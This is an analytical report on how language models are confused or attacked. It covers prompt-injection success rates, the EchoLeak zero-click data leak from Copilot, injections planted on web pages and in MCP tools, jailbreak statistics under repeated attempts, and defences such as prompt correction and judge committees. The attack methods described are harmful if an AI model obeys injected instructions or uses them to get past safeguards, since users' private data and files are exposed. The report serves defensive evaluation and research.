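| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 without added safeguards | Opus 5 without added safeguards | Opus 5 with added safeguards |
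|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 7.03%, 23 of 40 | 0.56%, 13 of 40 | 0.18%, 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 7.14%, 7 of 14 | 0.54%, 1 of 14 | 0.25%, 1 of 14 |
| Browsing the web | 10 | 31.5%, 81 of 129 | 3.70%, 11 of 129 | 0%, 0 of 129 |

In coding, fewer than 1 in 100 attempts against the unprotected Opus 5 succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in about a third of the scenarios. In the computer test, about 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in one scenario, where about 1 attempt in 13 worked.

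These tests favour the attacker in some ways, because real attackers usually don't know the exact setup, and they risk being detected when they try repeatedly. But the coding attacker had practised on earlier models, so it may have missed weaknesses specific to Opus 5.

No attack succeeded in the 129 browsing scenarios, which led to The Decoder's headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The article notes that this result requires the added safeguards. One of these checks incoming text for hidden instructions, and another blocks dangerous actions. If the scenarios were a random sample of real situations, attacks could still succeed in up to about 2.3% of such situations, at 95% confidence.

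Good results in one setting also don't always carry over to another. Claude Mythos 5 resisted the fixed attacks almost as well as Opus 5, with an attack success rate of 2.6% at 15 attempts, but 29.7% of the browser attacks on it succeeded without the added safeguards. Claude Sonnet 5 did worse than Mythos 5 on the fixed attacks, at 5.9%, but much better on the browser attacks, at 0.93%.

Older figures come from other tests, so they don't form a single trend, but they show how much the number of attempts matters. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates of 4.7% with one attempt and 63% with 100. VentureBeat reports, in figures from February 2026, that no attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in a coding test, but that the success rate in a test with a graphical interface rose from 17.8% for one attempt to 78.6% by the 200th.

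The large drop in successful injections from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 on the same tests shows that developers can make them much rarer without a guaranteed boundary between data and instructions, but not that they can eliminate them. Schneier likewise writes that specific cases are becoming much easier to block even if the general problem remains.

### Injections on the web and in products

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for prompt injections on public web pages. The search used Common Crawl, an archive that adds snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages each month. A program first looked for typical phrases, then Google's Gemini model judged the purpose of each match, and people reviewed the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, because articles about prompt injection quote examples of it.

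Many of the genuine injections were pranks, such as hidden text telling AI assistants to change their tone. Some site owners asked assistants to add useful context to their summaries, some promoted their businesses, and others tried to keep AI agents away. A few injections aimed to steal data, and several sites contained commands to delete the files of anyone whose assistant read the page. Google judged these attempts unsophisticated and the file deletion unlikely to succeed.

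Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It is hard to tell how much this matters without the underlying counts, since a rise from 25 pages to 33 would also be 32%. The search behind this figure excluded most social media and could miss unfamiliar phrasing. It counted attempted injections and did not measure how often AI systems obeyed them.

Injections also appear in the tools that developers connect to agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, Ox Security examined about 542,000 open-source software components between July and October 2026, including MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to AI agents. It found prompt injection or tool poisoning, which uses a tool to manipulate the agent, in 22% of the servers it had flagged as suspicious. The share among all servers must be lower, unless the company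 missed many cases. Ox Security sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

The best-documented leak is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes how an outsider without an account could extract an organization's data by sending one email. The email got past several defences, including Microsoft's filter for injection attempts, and the recipient didn't have to click on anything.

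Copilot was a confused deputy in this case. According to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, it could read emails, stored files, chats and internal documents, none of which the sender was allowed to read. Willison (2025) identifies three conditions that make such leaks possible in any product: access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send information out.

The security company Aim Labs reported the EchoLeak flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Field Effect, another security company, dates the fix to May. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) gives the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence that anyone exploited it maliciously. EchoLeak shows that an injection could extract private data from a widely used product.

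## How can the kinds of confusion and their risks be classified?

EchoLeak is easy to classify as a security risk because an outsider could have used it to read private data. A typo that changes a model's answer is harder to classify because it may be a nuisance in one system and a weakness attackers can exploit in another. Most published classifications deal with attacks, so they leave out much of the confusion that ordinary users encounter.

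### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists usually describe threats to information in terms of three properties. Derner, Batistič and colleagues (2024), in *A Security Risk Taxonomy for Prompt-Based Interaction With Large Language Models*, apply these to the exchange between a person and a model:

- Confidentiality means that only authorized people have access to the exchange.
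- Integrity means that the exchange stays accurate, valid and complete.
- Availability means that authorized users can reach the model when they need it and use it effectively.

Suppose an assistant summarizes a company's email. If it sends a private message to a stranger, confidentiality fails. If its summary puts a Tuesday meeting on Monday, integrity fails. If it produces gibberish or nothing, availability fails.

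These properties can fail without an attacker, as when a power cut shuts down a server, but some definitions count a failure as a violation only if an attacker caused it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an integrity violation as an attack that makes a system perform badly and produce output that suits the attacker. By this definition, a wrong answer caused by an innocent typo doesn't violate integrity, even if the consequences are serious.

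### Targets and goals

Derner and colleagues sort attacks by security property and by target. The table shows most of their attacks on users and models.

| Target | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | Eavesdropping on prompts and replies | Changing a prompt or reply on its way | Blocking prompts or replies; altering a prompt so that a very long reply buries the answer |
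| The model | Copying the model; finding out what its training data contained | Prompt injection | Sending prompts that need so much computation that the service slows down |

An attacker can also use a model against a third party, for example by having it write phishing emails or malicious code. Such attacks can affect any of the three properties.

Many of these attacks don't involve a confused model. An eavesdropper, for example, only needs access to the connection. Derner and colleagues demonstrated prompt tampering by inserting an instruction to answer wrongly before a question about the capital of Spain. ChatGPT followed the altered prompt and answered "Lisbon". In a real attack, the user would be the one deceived, because they wouldn't know that the prompt had changed.

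EchoLeak doesn't fit into any one cell of the table. It relied on prompt injection, which counts as an attack on the model's integrity, but it threatened the confidentiality of an organization's data. It also falls outside the attacks on users, because Derner and colleagues assume that these require unauthorized access to the connection between user and model, whereas an attacker using EchoLeak only had to send an email.

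Vassilev and colleagues avoid this problem by separating an attacker's technique from their goal. They list indirect prompt injection under availability, integrity and privacy, because an injected command can serve any of these goals. They also classify attackers by what they know and what they control, which could be the prompts, the training data, the model or the documents it reads. The EchoLeak attacker needed to control only one document, the email.

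NIST's scheme has a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting around the restrictions a system's owner has placed on it. Most jailbreaks belong here. For example, a model that has been jailbroken into explaining how to build a weapon may answer accurately, without delay and without revealing anyone's private data. The answer can endanger other people even if none of the three properties fails.

Both schemes deliberately leave out accidental failures. Derner and colleagues cover only malicious actors, and Vassilev and colleagues exclude flaws that cause failures without an attack, such as inaccuracy.

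### The size of the change

The *AI Safety Landscape* survey by Chen, Gong and colleagues sorts changes to a prompt by whether they affect characters, tokens, words or sentences. Token-level changes include adding short strings that look meaningless to a person but push a model towards a particular output with many different prompts.

These levels help a tester produce a wide range of changes, but they don't determine how the model should respond. For example, a paraphrase and a stray addition after the request are both sentence-level changes. The model has to recognize that the paraphrase makes the same request, but ignore the addition.

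The survey presents these changes as attacks, but one of its examples is the word "following" with a letter missing. A hurried user and an attacker could both type it, and the model would receive the same tokens from each, so no one could tell from the text what the sender wanted.

Chen, Gong and colleagues also rate risks by severity and by how well developers can control them. They consider sensitivity to input changes moderately to highly severe but relatively controllable, because developers can test the model and improve its training. Risks become more severe and harder to control when a system combines a model with safeguards and tools, since a fault in one part can spread to others. These ratings are the researchers' judgments, not measurements.

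### How hard an attack is

*Securing Educational LLMs* (Zahid, Sewwandi and colleagues, 2025) collects fifty attacks on models and their infrastructure, such as servers, and grades them by complexity. An attack has low complexity if it takes a single step or little expertise, medium if it takes several steps but no specialized tools, and high if it takes advanced skills or detailed knowledge of the system. Disguising a text by changing words or characters has low complexity, and planting instructions in a document that the model will retrieve has medium complexity.

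The grades are rough, and some are inconsistent. The paper rates the complexity of poisoning a specialized dataset as medium in its text but low in its table. It rates adding a backdoor during fine-tuning as medium in the text but high in the table.

Zahid and colleagues then assessed the risk of each attack to schools and universities with DREAD, a scoring system that averages five ratings from 0 to 10:

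Risk = (damage + reproducibility + exploitability + affected users + discoverability) / 5.

Three of the five ratings concern how easily someone could find, carry out or repeat an attack, so an easy attack can outrank a more harmful one. Misleading output has a damage rating of 5, and a data breach has 7.5. An attack that produces misleading output and gets 10 on the other four ratings would have a risk score of 9, while a data breach that gets 5 on those four would have a risk score of 5.5.

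Of the four attacks the paper calls critical, three have low complexity and one has medium. Zahid and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are subjective and that other experts would probably give different ones.

The paper's list also shows that accidents fit awkwardly into a classification of attacks. It includes "hallucination attacks", in which a model makes things up, but the paper attributes these to harmless but poorly written prompts or badly functioning models, so there is no attacker.

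### The OWASP list

Developers often consult the list of the ten main risks for applications that use language models from OWASP (2026), a non-profit foundation for software security. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the order in the August 2026 edition:

1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency
4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
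6. Unbounded consumption
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses
10. Improper output handling

The list mixes causes, consequences and design flaws. Prompt injection is a way to attack a system, disclosure is a possible result, and excessive agency means the system can do too much with its tools and permissions. One incident can involve all three, so adding up the incidents in each category could count some more than once.

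For the 2026 edition, OWASP compared experts' rankings with thousands of real incidents, but this comparison alone did not determine the order. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that prompt injection came first for the third year running, although relatively few cases were recorded. Such attacks may be rare, or victims may not notice or report them.

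Security companies also differ on how closely expert opinion matched the incident data. In OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury of the company Zenity says that the match was clearest on excessive agency, which rose from sixth to third place. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* says that the two matched fully only on sensitive information disclosure. According to Invicti, misinformation also ranked far higher in the incident data than in the final list, where it is seventh.

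The OWASP list covers more than attacks. It includes misinformation, which a model can produce without an attacker. A guide to the list, SecureLayer7's *OWASP Top 10 LLM And GenAI Security Risks And Preventions*, also describes an "unintentional injection", in which a company hides instructions in a job advertisement to detect applications written with AI. An applicant asks a model to improve a CV for the job, and the model follows the hidden instructions and flags the application. "Unintentional" describes the applicant's part better than the company's, since the company meant to catch such applicants. The email in the previous section that led Phi-3 to send a confirmation is a clearer example of an accidental injection, because its request was part of an ordinary invitation.

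### Attacks that aim at incoherent output

Most attacks on models aim for a particular result, such as a leaked file or a forbidden answer, but an attacker may also want the model to stop working properly. In *Adversarial Confusion Attack*, Hoscilowicz and Janicki (2025) altered a screenshot of a web page so that multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, described it incoherently or were confidently wrong about it. They suggest that website owners could use such images to keep AI agents away. Owners would see this as a defence, but the agents' users would lose a service.

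The attack tries to make the model as uncertain as possible about its next token. Hoscilowicz and Janicki measured its success with the Effective Confusion Ratio:

ECR = H(altered image) / max[H(original image), H(image with random noise)],

where H is the entropy of the next-token distribution, calculated from the 50 highest-scoring tokens. A ratio above 1 means that the altered image caused more uncertainty than either the original or random noise.

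The experiment used four open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The table gives the highest average ratio in each setting.

| Setting | Unlimited changes | Imperceptible changes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image, tested on the models used to create it | 5.08 | 2.30 |
| Whole image, tested on a model from another family | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| A patch covering about 9% of the page, tested on the models used to create it | 3.05 | Not reported |

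When the attack could change the image without limit, it also misled some proprietary models. GPT-5.1, o3, GPT-4o and Nova Pro gave coherent descriptions of things that weren't there, such as a football match. Gemini 3.0 identified the image as noise, and Grok 4 classified it as a jailbreak and refused to describe it. When the changes were imperceptible, the proprietary models described the web page accurately.

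The ratios cover only the first token of each reply, so they don't measure how incoherent the replies were. At that token, the model may just be splitting probability between "The" and "This". A large ratio can also come from a small starting value. If the entropy rises fivefold from 0.1 to 0.5 bits, one token can still have a probability of about 90%.

Unlimited changes also make it unclear what the correct answer is. If they turn the web page into noise, a model that no longer describes the page isn't making a mistake, but a model that describes a football match is still wrong. The imperceptible changes test robustness more fairly because a person would still see the same page. These changes raised entropy in the models used to create them but had little effect on other models.

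The open models sometimes broke down into repetition or claimed that they couldn't see the image. The proprietary models did neither, and mostly invented objects or switched to a non-English script. A confident description of something that isn't there is primarily a failure of integrity, because the user receives a reply that looks usable. It could also make an agent useless on the website, but Hoscilowicz and Janicki didn't test agents on multi-step tasks.

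### A combined classification

The table below is this report's own synthesis, not a published standard. It classifies confusion by what the model should have kept constant, so it covers both accidents and attacks. In the table, integrity fails whenever a reply is no longer accurate and complete, even if no attacker is involved.

| Kind of confusion | What should stay constant | Which metric applies | How it arises by accident | How an attacker gains | Which property fails |
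|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface form | The answer, when only spelling, layout or wording changes | Sensitivity, PromptSensiScore, POSIX or performance spread | A user mistypes, or software changes a line break | A filter or code checker misjudges the input | Integrity |
| Irrelevant content | The answer to the original question | Performance drop rate | A user pastes in an unrelated sentence | The model makes errors or writes longer, costlier replies | Integrity; availability if the replies become unusable |
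| Language | The requested or expected language of the reply | Line-level and word-level pass rates | The training data contains too much English | The reply becomes unusable; researchers haven't shown any further gain | Availability, if the user can't read the reply |
| Refusal boundary | The decision to answer or refuse, when the intent is the same | Share of paraphrase pairs with different decisions; for harmful requests, the share that succeed in any wording | A harmless request contains a word such as "kill" | One wording gets a harmful answer | Availability for a wrong refusal; for a harmful answer, NIST's misuse category |
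| Instructions versus data | The user's task, whatever a document says | Separation score; attack success rate for a stated number of attempts | An ordinary email asks its reader to reply | The assistant leaks data or acts on the attacker's behalf | Any of the three, depending on the command |

Suppose a customer misspells a word in a complaint, and a company's model files the complaint as a question. This is surface-form confusion, and the security property that fails is integrity. A spammer who misspells a word to get a message past a filter causes the same kind of confusion and the same failure, but the spammer benefits from the mistake. Incident records should therefore note separately whether there was an attacker.

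If a customer writes in Korean and the model answers in English, the error belongs in the language row. The reply may be only a minor annoyance to a customer who can read English, but the service is effectively unavailable to one who can't, even though the server is working.

Wrongly refusing a paraphrased request, such as one asking how to "kill" a frozen program, is a refusal-boundary error that compromises availability. An automated system that always sends the same prompt may be refused every time.

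An email that redirects an assistant belongs in the instructions-versus-data row. If the assistant forwards a private file, confidentiality fails. If it puts a false statement in a summary, integrity fails, and if it deletes messages the user needs, availability fails. The kind of confusion is the same in each case, so it isn't enough to predict the harm.

In Hoscilowicz and Janicki's experiments, visual noise in an image made a model reply in another script when asked in English to describe the image. This case fits two rows because the noise is irrelevant content and the reply is in the wrong language.

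The irrelevant-content and language rows overlap because the first describes a change to the input and the second describes a fault in the output. If an organization assigned each incident to only one row, its counts would depend on whether staff looked at the prompt or the reply. Recording both rows would also help developers fix the problem, since they could remove the noise from the image or check the language of the reply before the user sees it.

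## Does a high sensitivity score mean a model is easy to attack?

A high sensitivity score doesn't necessarily mean a model is easy to attack. The score measures how much a model's behaviour varies, usually on average, while an attacker may need only one failure. A model whose behaviour varies very little can still fail against almost anyone who keeps trying. A model with no safeguards always complies, so its behaviour doesn't vary at all.

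### Two models with the same average

In a constructed example, models G and H receive many harmful requests, each worded in many ways. Model G answers 1% of the wordings of every request. Model H answers every wording of 1% of the requests and refuses every wording of the rest.

| | Model G | Model H | A model without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success per attempt | 1% | 1% | 100% |
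| Pairs of wordings with different decisions | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Requests answered at least once in 100 independent attempts | 63% | 1% | 100% |

The second row applies PromptSensiScore to refusals. If an attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, two attempts have different results with probability 2p(1 − p). This is highest when p is one half and zero when p is 0 or 1, so a score of zero can mean that the safeguard stops every attempt or none. Model G's score of 0.02 easily meets Zhuo and colleagues' standard for a highly robust model, yet 100 attempts are enough to get an answer to most requests.

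Model G is the easier target for a patient attacker. Model H may be worse if the few requests it fails to refuse are dangerous ones, because anyone who makes them gets an answer on the first try.

The 63% for model G (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) assumes that the 100 attempts are independent. Sending the same prompt 100 times at temperature zero usually produces nearly the same reply each time, so the figure stays near 1%. If 100 rewordings are so similar that they are equivalent to ten independent attempts, the figure is about 10%. If an attacker learns from failures, and the chance of success rises from 1% on each of the first 50 attempts to 3% on each of the next 50, the figure is 87%. Model H stays at 1% in all these cases.

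### How quickly repeated attempts add up

Real models fall somewhere between G and H. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds of attack on Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini, using 159 harmful requests. After 1,000 attempts per request, the attacks had succeeded at least once on 72% to 100% of the requests, depending on the attack, the model and the judge.

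One attack only made random changes to letters and capitalization, much like typos. With a single attempt against GPT-4.1-mini, it did worse than an attack that used a specially trained model. By 15 attempts it had overtaken the trained attack, and by 1,000 it had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for the other. Anyone ranking the two by single attempts would therefore have misjudged which was the greater threat to a model that allows many attempts.

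The reversal depends on how the chance of success varies between requests. If p is the chance of success per attempt on one request, the share of requests on which the attack succeeds within N attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ over all requests. This share soon levels off when the attack works often on some requests and hardly ever on others, as with model H, but it keeps rising when the attack has a small chance on every request, as with model G.

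Feng and colleagues describe this variation with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for values between 0 and 1. For large N it gives

share of requests that still hold ≈ C × N^(−α),

where C and α are constants fitted to the data. With an α of 0.4, ten times as many attempts multiply the remaining share by 10^(−0.4), or about 0.4. If 40% of requests have held for 100 attempts, about 16% should hold for 1,000. (One passage in the paper says that risk grows faster when α is small, which is the reverse of what this formula gives.)

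From 100 attempts per request, this method predicted the results at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which treats each request's observed success rate as its true rate, was off by 12 points. The simpler method goes wrong on requests that rarely succeed. A request with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt has a 61% chance of failing all 100 attempts, in which case the simpler method would put its success rate at zero. Over 1,000 attempts, the same request has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

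The formula uses a beta distribution, which gives every request some chance of success. It therefore implies that an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed with any request, so it can't describe a model like H. It also assumes that attempts are independent, so it doesn't cover attackers who learn from their failures.

Making many attempts also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 1,000, then 1,000 attempts would produce at least one false success on 63% of requests, even if the model's replies were all harmless. The two judges in this experiment differed by up to 10 points on the same attack and model, though this alone doesn't show which was wrong.

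### Successes that depend on the judge

In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tested whether an attack recorded as a success would be counted as a success again. They ran four attacks on five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and had a judge mark the results repeatedly. When they required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one, attack success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points, with one attack falling from 96% to 80%.

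The drop disappeared at a judge temperature of zero, so it came from randomness in the marking. Under the ten-verdict rule, another attack's success rate was 32% at a temperature of 1 and 86% at zero. These figures are rough because the experiment used only ten prompts per evaluation set, but comparing two published rates clearly means little if the judges had different settings.

Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that published success rates are systematically inflated, but the ten-verdict rule can understate them. If a reply is harmful and the judge recognizes this 90% of the time, the reply has only a 35% chance of being judged harmful ten times in a row. The rule also measures reliability, which an attacker may not need. A prompt that works five times out of ten is a poor basis for a benchmark, but an attacker can send it again if it fails.

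### Does uncertainty predict vulnerability?

Steindl, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Obfuscation Attacks and Large Language Model Uncertainty*, looked for a link between a model's uncertainty and how easily it can be pushed into a harmful answer. They tested the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2. They took three harmful requests that the models refused and rewrote each in convoluted language so that the models were unlikely to refuse it. They then had the 70-billion version simplify the rewritten requests. For every prompt, they sampled 25 answers and calculated the entropy of the output. The table shows the average entropy over the three requests.

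| Version of the request | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 142 | 88 |
| Convoluted | 346 | 265 |
| Simplified again | 180 | 115 |

Entropy was two to three times as high for the convoluted requests as for the plain ones, and this pattern held for every request and both models. Steindl and colleagues conclude that successful jailbreaks are associated with higher uncertainty.

Answer length could explain much of this. Refusals are often short, while the experiment allowed answers of up to 600 tokens, and a text's total entropy normally grows with its length. For example, if every token added 0.6 to the entropy, a 200-token refusal would score 120 and a full 600-token answer would score 360, even though the model was equally uncertain at each step. The paper doesn't mention a correction for length.

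The comparison is also between prompts, so it can't show that more uncertain models are easier to attack. The larger model had lower entropy in every case, but the paper gives no attack success rates that would show whether it was also harder to jailbreak. Entropy in this comparison measures uncertainty in the output, not sensitivity to wording.

A brief search found no later study that correlates models' sensitivity scores with attack success rates. The closest was *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations and their effect on attack success* (Machado, Macedo and colleagues, 2025), which measured how the success of attacks changes when other parts of the prompt are included or left out. It used 520 harmful requests and seven open models with at most 8 billion parameters.

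In one attack, which disguised the text of the request, removing a general instruction to be harmless raised the success rate against Llama 2 from 22% to 31%. The configuration that gave 22% gave 23% and 24% in two other comparisons, so the rise is larger than the variation between those runs. Removing a sentence about how to format the reply had a much greater effect. For one version of the model Zephyr, the rate fell from 96% to 0%. Disguising the requests made them less effective against another version of Zephyr, which gave harmful answers to 20% of the undisguised requests and 12% of the disguised ones.

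These results show that a success rate from a single prompt configuration can mislead, but they don't link vulnerability to sensitivity as the earlier sections define it. Removing an instruction to be harmless changes what the prompt asks for, so a model should respond differently. Machado and colleagues also didn't calculate a separate sensitivity score for ordinary tasks. The size of the changes can't replace that score, because a model with a success rate of 1.5% can fall by at most 1.5 points, while one at 96% can fall by up to 96 points.

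A correlation might also hold for one attack and not another. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) compares small models' attack success rates with their size, training data and scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Models with higher MMLU scores were much better at refusing openly harmful requests, but larger models were more susceptible to one of the subtler attacks. Confusion can even hinder an attacker, as it seemed to when models reconstructed text from embeddings in the wrong language.

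### Can confidence serve as an alarm?

Even if uncertainty doesn't identify vulnerable models, an operator might use it to catch individual attacks. Many companies don't release token probabilities, so the simplest approach is to ask the model how confident it is. This works only if the stated confidence falls when someone has tampered with the input.

Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tested this on question answering, mainly with Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5. They first used altered sentences from an existing benchmark that were not designed to affect confidence. The changes reduced accuracy, but stated confidence fell by at most 5%, so an alarm based on confidence would have missed most of the loss of accuracy.

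They then searched for typos, synonyms and other small changes that lowered the model's confidence as much as possible. The search succeeded on between under 5% and 85% of questions, depending on the model, the dataset and how they asked for a confidence score. When it succeeded, confidence fell by about 20 percentage points on average. The changes often altered the answer as well. On GPT-4o, the two methods tested lowered confidence by an average of 5 and 7 points across all questions, and changed 13% and 25% of the answers that had been correct.

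Obadinma and Zhu removed words from questions one after another, starting with the most important. The answers changed more and more often, but average confidence stayed high, within 15% of its original level, even when little of the question remained. Confidence fell most on questions whose answer changed, so it contains some information about tampering.

That information may be too weak to use when attacks are rare. Suppose one request in 1,000 is an attack, and an alarm catches 80% of attacks but also goes off for 5% of ordinary requests. Fewer than 2% of its warnings would be for real attacks.

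An attacker could also try to avoid a low-confidence alarm by looking for changes that produce wrong answers with high confidence. Obadinma and Zhu searched for changes that lower confidence. They note that attacks which raise it are possible but didn't test them. Formento, Foo and Ng (2025) showed in *Confidence Elicitation* that a model's stated confidence can give an attacker useful feedback, so displaying it to users carries a risk.

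Steindl and colleagues prefer entropy because, they argue, whatever leads a model to produce harmful output will partly invalidate its stated confidence. But entropy requires access to the model's probabilities, and Tan and colleagues found that it misses errors the model makes consistently.

### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

The choice of perturbations can matter more than their number. In another experiment, Obadinma and Zhu added words related to uncertainty to Llama-3-8B's instructions. Randomly chosen words lowered the model's average confidence by 0.3 points, while words selected by an automated search lowered it by 10.3. A test using only random words would have made the model look stable.

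Defences that pass fixed tests have failed against attackers who adapt to the defence. A published attack success rate therefore measures only how well particular attacks worked under particular conditions. If the judge is accurate, a high rate proves that a weakness exists, but a low rate may only mean that the testers missed one. A low sensitivity score has the same limit, because it covers only the rewordings the researchers tried.

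### What a security evaluation should report

A tester can't distinguish models G and H by an average, and some ways of testing don't reveal the difference either. The table shows what a tester could expect from three ways of dividing 1,000 independent attempts.

| Division of the attempts | Model G | Model H |
|---|---|---|
| 1 attempt on each of 1,000 requests | About 10 requests answered | About 10 requests answered |
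| 10 attempts on each of 100 requests | About 10 requests answered, nearly all of them once | About 1 request answered, all ten times |
| 100 attempts on each of 10 requests | About 6 requests answered | Probably none: a 90% chance |

The expected average is 1% in every cell. An evaluation should therefore state how many attempts it allowed per request and how the successes were spread across requests, for example how many never succeeded, succeeded occasionally or succeeded every time. Without the spread, a reader can't estimate what would happen with more attempts.

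It should also report the worst case, which is the request and kind of perturbation with the highest success rate. The tester should repeat that case with fresh attempts, because the highest of many results is partly luck. In the second row, the worst request for model G will usually have a measured success rate of at least 10%, although its true rate is 1%. If the rate stays high, it may matter more than the average, especially when the request concerns something dangerous.

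Finally, readers need to know who chose the perturbations and what they knew. A developer's list of paraphrases is a weaker test than a search by outside specialists who understand the defence and can adapt after each failure. If a language model marked the replies, the evaluation should include its name and temperature.

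## What reduces confusion, and what limits the harm when it remains?

Some remedies make a model less likely to be confused, for example by correcting a prompt before the model answers it. Others restrict what the model can do, so that it causes less harm when it is confused. Both kinds have drawbacks, usually extra computation or tasks that the system can no longer do.

### Correcting the prompt first

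*Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues, 2025) compared several remedies on Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 Large, a small Google model. The models judged whether sentences were grammatical, whether a text answered a question, and whether film reviews were positive. The researchers changed only the instructions, not the texts being judged, so one damaged instruction could spoil every answer. They used an automated search to find the typos or word substitutions that did the most harm.

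The simplest remedy is self-denoising, in which the model receives a few examples of corrected instructions and then rewrites the damaged instruction before starting the task. A repeated version rewrites the text until it stops changing, for up to five rounds. Another version uses a copy of the model trained on 2,900 pairs of damaged and clean texts. The table gives the performance drop rate, which is the share of accuracy lost.

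| Remedy | Typos | Substituted words | Average reduction in the drop | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.077 | 0.174 | – | – |
| Self-denoising | 0.016 | 0.130 | 41.7% | One run per instruction |
| Repeated self-denoising | 0.015 | 0.125 | 44.3% | Up to five runs per instruction |
| Repeated, with a trained copy | 0.030 | 0.072 | 59.2% | The same, plus training |
| Majority vote across wordings | 0.037 | 0.130 | 33.3% | One run per wording for every input |
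| Aligning hidden states | 0.053 | 0.113 | 33.8% | Training only |
| Perplexity smoothing | 0.110 | 0.182 | −16.3% | Scoring many candidate wordings |

Self-denoising removed about four fifths of the damage from typos but only a quarter of the damage from substituted words. A badly chosen synonym is harder to spot than a misspelling because it can look like what the writer meant. Repeating the correction added little. The trained copy handled substituted words much better than the untrained model but was worse at typos. Some of its training pairs came from PromptBench, the library that also supplied the test instructions, so familiarity may explain some of its advantage.

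Perplexity smoothing replaces words to make the instruction more predictable, and it made performance worse. A predictable instruction need not be the right one.

Correction takes more computation when the prompt changes often. A company that applies one instruction to 10,000 reviews has to correct it only once, but a chatbot would need an extra run for nearly every message. Correction can also remove something the user wanted to keep, such as the misspelling in a question about spelling. Accuracy on clean instructions hardly changed in this experiment, but none of the tasks depended on anything unusual in the instruction.

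### Training on changed prompts

The alignment method trains the model so that a damaged instruction produces nearly the same middle-layer hidden state as the clean one. It needs no extra runs after training. It performed better than basic self-denoising on substituted words but worse on typos.

Adversarial training works on the answers instead. Maloyan reviews this approach and gives its objective as

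min over θ of E [ max over x′ of L(f(x′), y) ],

where θ stands for the model's parameters, x′ for a changed version of the input, y for the correct answer, and L for the size of the model's error. The inner step looks for the change that causes the largest error, and the outer step adjusts the model to reduce that error. Searching for the worst change at every training step multiplies the cost of training. A cheaper method adds copies of the training examples with random typos, synonyms and missing words.

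Both methods have limits. Adversarial training can lower accuracy on clean inputs, because a model that ignores small differences may also miss the ones that matter. A model that handles word substitutions well may still fail on paraphrases, and defending against one kind of attack sometimes makes another more effective.

Training a model to treat equivalent prompts alike could in principle make it easier or harder to jailbreak, depending on which response the training teaches it to repeat. Agrawal and colleagues tested only classification, with no harmful requests, so their results don't show which happens. If the model repeats refusals too readily, it will become more consistent but also refuse more harmless requests. An evaluation of such training therefore has to measure both jailbreaks and refusals of harmless requests.

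### Combining several answers

In the majority-vote method, the model writes several versions of the instruction, answers each one, and returns the most common answer. This reduced the drop by a third, but every input needs several runs. All the versions also start from the same damaged instruction, so they can share a misreading. Voting also cannot correct an error that every wording produces, such as naming Toronto as the capital of Canada.

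Using different models reduces the risk of shared errors. Maloyan tested committees of judge models against an automated attack that could query its target up to 1,000 times. The attack success rate was the share of prompts on which the attack changed the verdict or moved the score by at least 2 points.

| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B alone | 73.8% |
| GPT-4 alone | 45.7% |
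| Claude 3 Opus alone | 42.9% |
| One of three filters | 58.4–67.5% |
| All three filters | 42.1% |
| Committee of three models | 39.4% |
| Committee of five | 26.8% |
| Committee of seven | 19.3% |

The thesis reports that committees of five to seven models lowered the success rate by 47 to 55 percentage points compared with Gemma, the most vulnerable single model. The improvement over Claude 3 Opus was smaller. Three models were hardly better, given margins of error of about 7 points, and seven models lowered it by about 24 points. Seven models also need about seven times the computation, but running them at the same time adds little delay.

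Independent errors alone don't explain the committee's 19.3% attack success rate. By the Condorcet jury theorem, a majority becomes more reliable as it grows if its members err independently and each is right more than half the time. But seven independent judges as good as Claude 3 Opus, each right 57% of the time, would reach the right verdict only about 65% of the time, so the attack would still succeed in about 35% of cases. Maloyan suggests that an attack designed for one model transfers only partly to others. If so, an attacker who can practise on the whole committee may succeed more than 19.3% of the time.

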